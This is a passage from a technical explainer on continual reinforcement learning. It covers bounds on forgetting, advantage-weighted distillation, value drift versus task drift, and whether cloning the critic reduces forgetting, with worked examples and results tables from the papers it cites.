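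The lemma explains why, in the earlier example, a small mistake at every step added up to a large loss. How often the robot reaches a state also matters. A mistake that reduces the return by 1.0 in a state the robot reaches once in 20 attempts lowers the average return by about 0.05, ignoring discounting. A mistake that reduces the return by 0.1 in every attempt lowers the average twice as much.

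Exact copying therefore fully protects the return. If the student's action probabilities equal the teacher's in every state the teacher visits, both follow the same paths with the same probabilities. The average advantage of a policy's own actions is zero, so the difference in return is also zero. This holds however wrong the agent's critic has become, because the lemma uses the true advantages and the critic plays no part in choosing actions. It requires that the old task has not changed and that the agent doesn't resume training with the faulty critic.

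### A bound on forgetting

When the copy is imperfect, using the lemma directly requires the states the new policy would visit on the old task. The agent can't collect these once the task is gone. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRL-VLA*, derive an upper bound that needs only the states the old policy visited:

$$\left|J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}})\right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; M\,\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\right]}$$

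where $M$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, that the old policy assigns to any action. In outline, the derivation has four steps:

1. Write the lemma's average over the new policy's states as an average over the old policy's states plus a correction for the shift between them.
2. Bound the correction by $M$ times the size of the shift. The size of the shift is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions.
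3. Replace the total variation distance with $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, which is never smaller. This is Pinsker's inequality, and it holds for both directions of KL.
4. Multiply by the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the lemma.

These steps give a correction of at most half the stated bound. Zeng and colleagues' proof omits the average over the old policy's states. That average is at most $M\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}/(1-\gamma)$, with the KL averaged as above. The other half of the bound covers it whenever $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, as it almost always is.

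For realistic numbers, the bound is far too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest advantage of 1 and an average KL of only 0.0001, it allows the return to change by up to 19,800 × 0.0141 ≈ 280. If the return must lie between 0 and 1, it can't change by more than 1, so the average KL would have to fall to about $10^{-9}$ before the bound ruled anything out. The derivation allows for a small deviation leading to states where every later action is as bad as the worst one, whereas a real robot can often recover.

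A different argument gives a much tighter result. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, studied models that answer questions about images and receive one reward at the end. They compare the probabilities of whole attempts:

$$\left|J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}})\right| \le B\,\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})\right]}$$

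Here $B$ is the largest possible difference in reward between two attempts, $H$ is the maximum number of steps, and the expectation is over the steps of the old policy's attempts. The KL between the two policies' distributions over whole attempts is $H$ times the average KL per step, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the difference in expected reward. The argument also works for a robot with a fixed time limit, because the dynamics are the same under both policies.

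With $B = 1$, $H = 100$ and an average KL of 0.0001, this bound is 0.07, so a success rate of 90% could fall to 83% at worst. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds roughly to a horizon of 100 steps, so the comparison with 280 is reasonably fair. Luo and colleagues' bound becomes uninformative once the average KL exceeds 0.02, even though a KL of 0.02 is still a fairly close match.

Zeng and colleagues infer from their bound that the size of the advantages is the fundamental driver of forgetting. An upper bound can't establish this, and Luo and colleagues' bound doesn't contain the advantages. The lemma better supports the more modest conclusion that errors in the copy reduce performance more where the advantages are large, provided the robot visits those states often enough.

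Small errors would still add up if the agent acted on copied values. Kakade and Langford cite the standard result that an agent's return can fall by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if it chooses actions greedily using estimates of $V$ that are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of 0.02, the bound is 3.96, which again exceeds the whole range of a return between 0 and 1.

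### Weighting the penalty by what is at stake

If some mistakes cost more than others, the penalty could be stronger where they do. VIPER, a method from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), does this when it compresses a neural network policy into a decision tree. It lets the current tree act, has the teacher supply the correct action for each state, and trains the next tree on all the data so far. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, VIPER samples each state in proportion to

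$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is how much the agent would lose by taking the worst action once and then following the teacher. For a teacher that always takes the best action, the weight is 1 when the Q-values are 1 and 0, and 10 when they are 10 and 0. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER produces significantly smaller trees than DAgger, a similar algorithm that uses only the teacher's actions. A small tree can't match the teacher everywhere, so it helps to be accurate where accuracy matters most.

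The same weight could multiply the KL penalty on each stored state. Suppose training on the block pushes down the score of the better drawer action with a steady gradient of 0.15, and $\beta = 1$. Without weights, the student's probability for that action settles 0.15 below the teacher's in both states, which lowers expected return by 0.15 in one and 1.5 in the other. With weights of 1 and 10, the shortfalls in probability are 0.15 and 0.015, and expected return falls by 0.15 in both states.

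VIPER's weight can also be misleadingly large. If a state's three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −100, the weight is 110, even though choosing the second-best action instead of the best lowers the expected return by only 0.1 and the student may never choose the terrible one. When actions are continuous, finding the worst one also requires a search. A better weight might count only actions the student is likely to take.

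Weighting by return is simpler but less closely tied to how much return a mistake loses. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) multiplies the squared error on each action by a function of the return that followed the action. If that function rises with return, a state with Q-values of 100 and 99 gets more weight than one with Q-values of 10 and 0, although the wrong action loses only 1 in the first state and 10 in the second.

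#### When the teacher's advice doesn't help

Other methods weight individual actions by advantage, usually because the teacher makes mistakes. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026), an agent queries a vision-language model for advice when its own policy is uncertain. Copying bad advice would make the agent more confident in a mistake and less likely to query the model again. The method therefore gives each suggested action a weight based on its advantage, as estimated by a critic trained on the actual rewards.

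Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, tested how often a teacher's preferences help a language model. They took 512 answers to reasoning problems, replaced one token (a word or part of a word) with the teacher's favourite, and let the student finish. The teacher was either a larger model or the student itself with access to extra information such as the solution. The figures are percentages of answers:

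| Teacher | Replaced token | Fixed the answer | No change | Spoiled the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Random | 6.9 | 85.1 | 8.0 |
| Larger model | Highest KL | 9.6 | 80.6 | 9.8 |
| Informed student | Random | 8.6 | 83.4 | 8.0 |
| Informed student | Highest KL | 9.0 | 81.4 | 9.6 |

Even where the two models disagreed most, following the teacher changed the result in only about a fifth of cases, and was as likely to hurt as to help. KL was therefore a poor predictor of which tokens mattered.

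Imitating a better teacher can hurt a student that can't carry out the teacher's method reliably. Suppose a problem can be solved by a hard method or an easy one. The teacher succeeds 90% of the time with the hard method, while the student succeeds 20% of the time with the hard method and 60% with the easy one. Moving 10% of the student's attempts from the easy method to the hard one lowers its success rate by 4 percentage points. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that a small step towards the teacher can reduce the student's reward in this way, and that adding the task reward to the distillation loss doesn't always prevent it.

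Their method weights each teacher action by its advantage under the student, and estimates that advantage from the student's own attempts, without a critic. It makes the student's actions more likely after a successful attempt, especially those the teacher favours, and after a failed attempt it shifts probability from them to the teacher's alternatives. With a larger model as teacher, a small student solved 35.0% of a set of competition maths problems, compared with 32.1% for ordinary forward KL and 32.6% for reverse KL. With the informed student as teacher, the gain was much bigger, from 15.6% to 35.0%. One model scored 32% on biology, compared with 44% for unweighted distillation, but that test had only 50 questions.

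These results support weighting when a student is learning a new skill and can still collect rewards for it. None of these methods was built to protect an old skill through later tasks, so it is uncertain whether weighting would reduce forgetting. An agent that has moved on from the drawer can't try it again to estimate the advantages, so a VIPER-style weight is more practical. It adds one number to each stored state. The agent should record that number before training on the block begins, because the critic's estimates for the drawer may change after that.

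## What is value drift, and when does it do harm?

Value drift is a growing gap between the critic's estimates and the correct values. The gap can open because the estimates change or because the correct values do. A saved copy of the old agent corrects the error if the estimates changed, but preserves it if the correct values changed.

### Estimate drift and task drift

Suppose the critic has correctly learned that pulling the drawer handle is worth 0.90. The robot then trains on the block, which changes weights that the critic also uses for drawer states. The estimate for pulling the handle falls to 0.30, although the drawer works as before. This change in the estimate is value drift.

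Now suppose the estimate stays at 0.90, but someone fits a latch to the drawer, so pulling rarely opens it any more and is worth only 0.20. We call this task drift.

| | Correct value of pulling | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| After learning the drawer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Estimate drift | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Task drift | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Training the critic to match the saved value of 0.90 would remove the error in the second row but preserve the error in the third. A saved policy has the same weakness, because it keeps pulling after someone fits the latch.

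*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for any model that learns from a changing stream of data. In virtual drift, new kinds of input appear but the right answers for old inputs stay the same. In real drift, the right answer for an old input changes. For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for touching a certain object. The drift is virtual if a different object appears that the robot should leave alone, and real if the robot starts being punished for touching the original object. Virtual drift often leads to estimate drift, while real drift produces task drift. When a new task contradicts an old one, forgetting may even be desirable.

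The correct value can also switch back and forth. *Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2022) describes a small world of four rooms where the goal is in the room below the agent in one task and in the room to its left in another. From the same starting square, a step down has a high Q-value in the first task and a low one in the second. Neither task has changed, but a critic without a task label can output only one value for that step, so its old estimate becomes wrong at every switch.

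Research on continual learning has mostly avoided such conflicts. Bagus and Gepperth (2022), in *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning*, expect virtually all the usual methods to have difficulty when one state needs different Q-values in different tasks. They excluded contradictions from their own experiments, in which a simulated robot followed a straight line, then a line with left turns, then one with turns in both directions. Good results on tasks like these are weak evidence of how well a method handles task drift.

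If the robot can try the drawer again, it can tell the two kinds of drift apart by running the old policy and comparing the average return with the saved estimate. A return near 0.90 means the saved estimate is still right and the current critic has moved away from it, while a return near 0.20 means the task has changed. Comparing camera images would be less reliable, because a latched drawer can look like an unlatched one. Cossu and colleagues likewise recommend detectors based on prediction errors for real drift and detectors that compare inputs for virtual drift.

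### How much do estimates move during training?

Network outputs shift a lot even when the task stays the same. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study churn, which is the change in a network's outputs for data outside the current training batch. If an update changes the critic's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the value churn for a state and action outside the batch is

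$$c_Q(s,a) = Q_{\theta'}(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Policy churn is the corresponding change in the policy's actions.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the highest-valued action changed in DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, on 15 Atari games. A single update on 32 transitions changed it in about 9% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states.

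In further tests, Schaul and colleagues kept the data distribution fixed or trained the network on actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets. Neither change reduced churn much, but replacing the deep network with a linear one did. Small gaps between Q-values also contributed, and an algorithm that widened the gaps had less churn.

Churn is not necessarily harmful. It made the agents try different actions, and many of them learned well without deliberate random exploration. The values may also fluctuate around the right level. They drift only if the changes build up, which is more likely when the agent has no data from the old task to correct them. Tang and Berseth describe one way this can happen: value churn alters how the critic updates the actor, the actor's new choices alter the critic's targets, and errors in each make the other's errors worse.

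Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* that churn can get worse over a sequence of tasks as a network loses its ability to learn. The gradients for different states become more alike, so an update for one state has a larger effect on the others. Penalising churn improved learning in a range of continual environments. However, the researchers scored each agent on the task it was currently training on, so this is evidence about plasticity, not forgetting.

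### When does a drifted critic change what the agent does?

If the robot has a separate actor and just runs its old drawer policy, the critic's estimate for pulling could fall from 0.90 to −5 without changing how the robot moves.

Value drift affects behavior more directly when the agent chooses actions by their Q-values, as a DQN does. If the estimate for pulling falls to 0.30 while the estimate for pushing stays at 0.40, the robot will push at its next attempt. Tang and Berseth's experiments fit this distinction. Penalizing value churn clearly improved DoubleDQN but helped the actor-critic algorithms TD3 and SAC only slightly. Penalizing policy churn often helped TD3 and SAC more. Tang and Berseth suggest this is because the actor is what interacts with the environment, and because both algorithms already use a slowly changing copy of the critic for their targets.

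Training the critic can also damage the actor through layers they share. Suppose the actor computes a score of $2x$ for pulling and 0 for pushing, where $x$ is a feature from the shared layers. With $x = 0.69$, the robot pulls with probability 0.80. If training the critic on the block moves $x$ to 0.20 in this state, the probability falls to 0.60, even though no weight in the actor's own layers has changed. Policy distillation on stored drawer states would counteract this.

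### What happens when training resumes?

Once the robot returns to the drawer and starts training again, errors in the critic can harm a separate actor. The amount of harm depends on how the algorithm uses the critic's estimate.

Take the earlier policy that pulls with probability 0.8, where the correct values are 0.90 for pulling, 0.40 for pushing and 0.80 for the state. Some algorithms wait for the return and subtract the critic's estimate of $V(s)$ as a baseline. The result scales the update to the scores. Each pull changes the score for pulling in proportion to 0.2 times the result, and each push in proportion to −0.8 times the result. Assuming that each action always earns its expected return, the updates are:

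| Critic's estimate of V | Update after a pull | Update after a push | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (correct) | +0.02 | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| 0.00 (drifted) | +0.18 | −0.32 | +0.08 |

The average update is the same, so the error introduces no bias. But it makes the updates noisier, raising their standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.20, so the robot may need more attempts to learn.

Bootstrapping is more dangerous. Suppose pulling leads to a half-open drawer with a correct value of 0.91, and pushing leads to a closed drawer with a correct value of 0.40. There is no reward yet. While the robot was training on the block, the critic's estimate for the half-open drawer fell to 0.30, but the other estimates stayed the same. The estimated advantage of pulling is now

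$$0 + 0.99 \times 0.30 - 0.80 = -0.50$$

instead of +0.10. The estimated advantage of pushing is still −0.40. The average update to the score for pulling is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.50) + 0.2 × (−0.8) × (−0.40) = −0.016, and training makes the correct action less likely.

The robot can still recover, because whenever it pulls, it reaches the half-open drawer and collects data that can correct the estimate. But as it pulls less often, these corrections become rarer. The robot keeps the skill if the critic recovers faster than the actor deteriorates, which is a good reason to train the critic first. The fine-tuning procedure in *Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2024) freezes the actor for the first 200 episodes while the critic trains. It also draws half of each batch from old data at first and reduces this share to zero over 3,000 episodes.

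In this example the ranking reverses only because the two next-state estimates have drifted by different amounts. If both had fallen by 0.61, pulling would still look better than pushing. But an equal error becomes harmful if training corrects it unevenly. Suppose the critic values pulling at 0.30 and pushing at −0.20. The robot explores pushing first, and the critic raises that estimate to its correct value of 0.40. Pushing now looks better than pulling, although the critic has become more accurate.

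### Evidence from agents that resume training

The closest measurements come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset before it collects its own experience. The task stays the same when the agent starts practising, much as it does for a robot returning to an old drawer, but the critic's initial errors come from the offline training rather than from learning another task.

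Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, studied conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deliberately lowers the estimates for actions missing from the dataset. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the agent lost much of its skill when practice began, then recovered as its Q-values rose to a realistic level. The researchers attribute the loss to the uneven correction just described, in which poor actions look good because their actual returns exceed the critic's low estimates for better ones. Their remedy, Cal-QL, stops CQL from pushing an estimate down once it is below the value of the policy that collected the data. It outperformed the alternatives on 9 of 11 tasks, which supports the explanation.

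Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, came closer to measuring estimate drift directly. They varied the amount of old data in each training batch and tracked the gap between the critic's estimates and their bootstrapped targets. With less old data in the batches, the gap grew on old data but stayed small on new data. A critic can therefore fit its current batches while its estimates on older data get worse. The gap measures how well the estimates agree with one another, so it doesn't directly show how far they are from the true returns.

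Without any old data, CQL and another algorithm, IQL, fell to a success rate of nearly 0% on a simulated kitchen task and never recovered. Cal-QL also dropped but returned to its old level. Zhou and colleagues use "unlearning" for a temporary drop and "forgetting" for damage that further training can hardly repair. They attribute the damage to a downward spiral in which the critic's targets include low estimates for unfamiliar actions, and bootstrapping spreads these to the states the agent visits. By the time the estimates recover, the policy has lost its skill.

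Their remedy is a warm-up in which the old policy first acts for 5,000 steps without training. The agent then learns from this data and its new experience. On a real robot arm inserting a block with pegs into a frame, the number of successful attempts rose from 13 to 20 out of 20 after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up.

### Is the critic the main cause?

In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this by penalising changes to the critic. They turned the old and new Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and added the KL divergence between them to the critic's loss. A stronger penalty slowed the critic's drift, but the agents still lost their skills early in practice. Varying the length of the warm-up did not reliably prevent this loss either. These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose agents also got worse at first but recovered quickly.

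Cho and colleagues got better results by penalising the actor's KL divergence from the old policy and gradually reducing the penalty to zero. Across six simulated robot tasks, this greatly reduced the early loss and gave the best average final success rate. The benefit was largest when the old policy was already good.

The experiment doesn't rule out critic errors as a cause. Softmax probabilities don't determine the level of the Q-values, so the penalty could not keep that level fixed. The penalty also kept the critic close to estimates that may have been wrong from the start. Cho and colleagues don't rule out critic errors either. Their analysis suggests that keeping the actor near its old policy helps partly because the agent then stays in states where the old critic is more reliable.

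Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found a cause on the actor's side. Many offline algorithms train a model of the actions in the dataset and keep the agent close to it. If this model keeps training after the dataset is gone, it learns from the agent's own recent actions and so shifts along with the agent. Freezing the model when practice began, while the critic kept learning, raised the final success rate from 0.40 to 0.85 on a task with cubes and from 0.19 to 0.71 on a football task. In one of the algorithms, the frozen model proposes several actions and the critic picks one, so a critic error can only lead to an action that is plausible under the model. Freezing did not help when the model was a simple normal distribution, which can't represent several distinct ways of doing a task.

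Discarding the old critic may sometimes be best. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained only an actor on the dataset, then gave it a new critic and a short warm-up on the same data. This matched or beat the usual method on most tasks, and on one puzzle it raised success from less than 0.4 to about 0.7. But the usual method also trains the actor with the critic's help, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the critic. The warm-up also needs the old data. Zhou and colleagues found that starting from the old critic sped up learning in mazes, where the dataset covered many situations, but didn't help further in some other domains. The old critic is probably worth keeping if it was accurate over a wide range of states; otherwise, a new one is safer.

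### When the teacher is out of date

A frozen teacher works well in these experiments because the task stays the same. Suppose instead that someone has fitted the latch and that pushing now releases it. Pulling is worth 0.20 and pushing 0.90, but the teacher still pulls with probability 0.8. If the agent maximises its Q-value minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the teacher, Cho and colleagues give the best policy in each state as

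$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Even with correct Q-values, the robot can go on making the old mistake:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Probability of pulling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 |

Cho and colleagues reduce $\beta$ linearly. If it starts at 1, it is 0.5 halfway through the period and 0.1 after 90% of it. In their experiments, a constant penalty also prevented the early loss of skill, but it could limit final performance, especially when the old policy was not very good.

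Fading suits an agent that only needs to be good at its current task. Under fading, a robot with many skills would lose protection for all of them, including those that are still correct. Cossu and colleagues note that a mild change may leave most old knowledge valid. If only one drawer has a latch, it is better to remove the stored states for that drawer and keep the penalty everywhere else. To do this, the robot must know which drawer has changed, which it can learn only by trying the drawer or being told.

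Another option is to keep the old policy as a source of possible actions and let an up-to-date critic choose among them. Islam and colleagues found that an agent could still improve this way when its dataset was poor. They didn't test it on changed rewards, and it can't help if the old policy never proposes the action that is now correct.

#### Separate outputs for conflicting tasks

If both versions of a task will come up again, the agent needs to keep two answers for the same state. Kessler and colleagues rewarded agents for pointing a simulated pendulum 90° to one side in one task and 90° to the other side in the next. An agent that replayed data from both tasks but couldn't keep two answers learned to hold the pendulum upright, which was wrong for both.

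Their method, OWL, gives each task its own output layer and protects the shared layers with EWC. It also empties the replay buffer at the start of each task. These are the median scores on five small mazes that differ in where the wall and the gap are:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Replay with one set of outputs | 0.01 |
| OWL, inferring the task | 0.59 |
| OWL, given the task label | 0.85 |
| Separate outputs and a stored buffer for every task | 0.99 |

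Separate outputs remove the conflict, but estimates can still drift as the shared layers change. With task labels, the score fell to 0.45 without EWC, and replacing EWC with distillation of the old Q-function gave the same score. Kessler and colleagues suggest that distillation is less suited to predicting values than to classification. Distillation may also have failed to help because they matched the old outputs on states from the current task.

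Without a label, the agent must work out which output layer to use. Choosing the one with the highest Q-value failed, probably because each layer predicts the return for its own goal and can give a high value when that goal would be nearby, even if the current task has a different goal. OWL favours the layer whose predictions best match the rewards received. Choosing a layer at random at every step also did fairly well, and OWL's advantage over it was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

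A task label helps only if it changes when the task does. If someone fits the latch and the robot still receives the label "drawer", the separate output layer preserves its values even though they are now outdated.

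## Does copying the value function as well reduce forgetting?

Value cloning is an obvious remedy for a drifting critic. The algorithm saves the critic's estimates for old states and penalises departures from them, just as policy distillation does with action probabilities. Each stored state needs only one or two more numbers. In experiments so far, value cloning has helped agents that choose actions by their Q-values. It has shown no clear benefit for agents with a separate actor, but researchers have hardly tested it on such agents when they resume training on an old task, which is when they would need the old critic.

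### CLEAR copies both

CLEAR, the replay method of Rolnick and colleagues, uses one network to produce both the action probabilities and an estimate of $V$. As the agent acts, the algorithm stores each step in a buffer, along with the probabilities and the value estimate that the network gave at the time. Half of the training data is new experience and half comes from the buffer. Both halves go through ordinary actor-critic training, with a correction for the fact that an older policy chose the replayed actions. The replayed half also has two cloning losses:

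$$L_{\text{policy}} = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)} \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \big(V_\theta(s) - V_{\text{saved}}(s)\big)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that acted at the time, so the first loss is a forward KL. The policy loss is weighted by 0.01 and the value loss by 0.005. Rolnick and colleagues did not try hard to tune these weights.

The ordinary value loss has a weight of 0.5, 100 times that of value cloning. On a replayed state, it pulls the estimate towards a target computed from the stored rewards and the critic's current estimates. If that target has drifted to 0.30 and the saved value is 0.90, the two losses balance at (100 × 0.30 + 0.90) / 101 = 0.306. Value cloning at this strength can slow drift but do little to reverse it.

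The saved value may also be out of date. If the robot stored a drawer state when it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, the saved value is about 0.1, and the loss keeps pulling its value estimate towards 0.1 even after the robot has learned to succeed nine times out of ten. Old action probabilities have the same problem. Rolnick and colleagues expect the problem to fade as more of the buffer comes from better policies, but they present this as an intuition that needs further study.

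They tested the cloning losses on the three DMLab tasks that they also used to separate forgetting from interference:

| Training in sequence | Explore | Collect | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| Replay without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| Replay with both cloning losses | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |

Replay alone provides between 79% and 93% of the improvement, and cloning adds the rest. The researchers removed both cloning losses together, so the effect of value cloning alone is unknown. The scores are again averages over all of training, from three runs.

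CLEAR shows that an agent can still learn new tasks with weak value cloning. Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the sequence, and the agent learned it equally well however many tasks came before. The method needs no task labels, and its buffer can be small. When the buffer held 5 million of the 900 million frames, the scores were 30.33, 8.00 and 18.07.

### Penalising the critic of a robot arm

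The most direct tests use simulated robot arms. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk and colleagues protected only the actor and let the critic adapt freely to each task. They reasoned that the agent uses the critic only during training, so the critic has to estimate values only for the current task, and that penalizing changes to the critic would make it less able to learn. They acknowledge that letting the critic forget is controversial, because it has to start again when an old task returns. In an appendix, they applied EWC to both the actor and the critic at several strengths, and every version they plotted did much worse than EWC on the actor alone.

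In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues trained an agent on one task and then another, for all 100 ordered pairs of ten tasks, and varied which parts of the agent kept their weights. Forward transfer, measured by learning speed, was 0.20 from keeping the critic, 0.06 from keeping the actor, and 0.09 from using the old policy to collect the first data on the new task. Combining all three gave 0.35.

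An old critic is therefore a good starting point, but only if it can keep learning. Freezing all of its hidden layers and training only the output layer reduced transfer to −1.29, and the agent barely learned the second task. Freezing just the last two of the four hidden layers was harmless, with a transfer of 0.07, while freezing the first two gave −0.36. In image recognition, by contrast, the early layers are usually the ones worth reusing.

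#### The effect of value cloning on new tasks

The same researchers then tested value cloning itself. At the end of each task, their algorithm takes 10,000 states and actions from the replay buffer and labels them with the outputs of the trained actor and critic. While the agent learns the next task, one loss penalises the KL divergence from the saved action probabilities, and another penalises the squared error on the saved Q-values. Because the labels come from the end of the task, they are more up to date than CLEAR's.

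On the 100 pairs, an agent that started the second task with fresh weights and cloned only the old actor had a forward transfer of 0.01. Cloning the old critic too lowered forward transfer to −0.56, and learning was clearly slower on 77 pairs and clearly faster on 3. When the agent instead kept its old weights and used the old policy to collect its first data, forward transfer was 0.37 with only the actor cloned and −0.04 with both cloned.

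These results could reflect a badly chosen penalty weight, so the researchers also varied the weight on a sequence of ten tasks. They did this for cloning, for EWC, and for L2, a simpler penalty that protects every weight of the network equally. In each case they set the actor's penalty to its best value first. These are the average success rates over all ten tasks at the end:

| Weight of the critic penalty | Cloning | EWC | L2 |
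|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 0.00001 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.0001 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | not tested | 0.11 | 0.25 |

None of the critic weights improved performance significantly. The smallest made little difference, and the larger ones reduced performance severely. Giving the critic the same weight as the actor would have been a particularly bad choice. The best actor weights were 100 for cloning and 10,000 for EWC, and the table shows success rates of 0.48 and 0.11 when the critic has those weights.

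#### "No gain" and "harm"

Papers differ on whether penalising the critic harms performance or merely fails to improve it. The 2022 paper states in its appendix that the penalty does not significantly improve performance, but warns in its main text that the effect can be catastrophic. The 2021 paper had already called it harmful. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark of 3D game tasks that the agent sees as images, also concludes that critic penalties tend to lower performance. In 2026, *Don't Forget the Critic* summarised all three papers as having found harm. That is accurate for strong penalties, but it leaves out the weak penalties in the 2022 experiments, which had little effect.

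The average success rate falls if the agent forgets old tasks or fails to learn new ones. With cloning, forward transfer dropped from 0.34 without a critic penalty to −0.02 at a weight of 1 and −0.58 at a weight of 100, so much of the damage was to new learning. There was also little forgetting left for the penalty to prevent, since with only the actor cloned, success on a task fell by an average of just 0.02 between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence.

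The experiments therefore measured the drawbacks of value cloning much better than its possible benefit. None of the ten tasks was repeated, so the agent never had to resume training with an old critic. A longer version of the benchmark repeats the sequence, but it gives each repeated task a new output layer in both networks, so the agent would not train with the value estimate from the old output layer even if cloning had preserved it perfectly.

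### Agents that act on their values

For a DQN, which has no actor, protecting the values is a way of protecting the policy. *Don't Forget the Critic* tests value cloning on such agents. The algorithm stores a state, the action taken and the estimated Q-value, and adds this penalty to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{Q}} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_\theta(s_i,a_i) - Q_{\text{saved},i}\big)^2$$

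where $N$ is the number of stored samples in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty covers only the action the agent took. If the saved value for pulling the drawer is 0.90, the loss can keep that estimate fixed while the estimate for pushing drifts from 0.40 to 1.00, and the robot will then push. Lyle and colleagues found that students learned much better from the values of all actions than from the value of one, so saving the values of all actions might work better here too. The 2026 experiments did not compare the two.

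#### Three changes to the penalty

The basic version collects its samples when a task ends and applies the penalty from the second task on. The replay buffer held 50,000 steps and each task lasted 300,000, so every sample came from the last sixth of training on that task. If the agent had failed to learn the task, or had recently got worse at it, the penalty would preserve its bad value estimates from then on.

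The researchers made three changes:

1. Continuous collection: the algorithm adds samples to the store throughout training.
2. Refreshed targets: while the agent trains on a task, the algorithm regularly replaces that task's saved Q-values with the network's current estimates.
3. Immediate regularisation: the penalty applies as soon as the store contains any samples, even during the first task.

Refreshing the saved values lets them follow a task that has changed, such as a drawer with a new latch, but it could also overwrite good values. If the critic's estimate for pulling has fallen from 0.90 to 0.30 by the time the robot returns to the drawer, an early refresh would replace the saved 0.90 with 0.30. The method relies on the penalty to prevent such a fall while the robot works on other tasks.

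#### Results in the Room tasks

The main experiment used five versions of a small game called Room, in which the agent has to find a staircase. The first version only randomises the start and the goal. Others limit what the agent can see, add monsters or add traps, and the fifth combines all the difficulties. The agents went through the sequence four times, with ten runs per method. These are the average returns on the first and fifth tasks over the whole of training, including periods of training on other tasks:

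| Method | Task 1 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| DoubleDQN | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| EWC | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Basic penalty | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Refreshed targets | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Continuous collection | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Continuous collection and refreshed targets | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Continuous collection and immediate regularisation | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| All three changes | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The basic penalty greatly improved performance on the fifth task but reduced it on the first. The low first-task average combines runs that did well with runs that failed completely. The standard error was 0.11 over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.35. The researchers compare this to primacy bias, an agent's tendency to stay stuck with what it learned from its earliest experience. An agent that learned the first task badly stored bad values and then also did poorly on the similar third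 and fourth tasks.

The results only partly support this explanation. Some runs still failed after the targets were refreshed, which suggests that outdated targets were not the whole problem. Immediate regularisation made the runs much more consistent, even without refreshing. Continuous collection alone was much worse than the basic penalty, although the paper's text describes it as an improvement.

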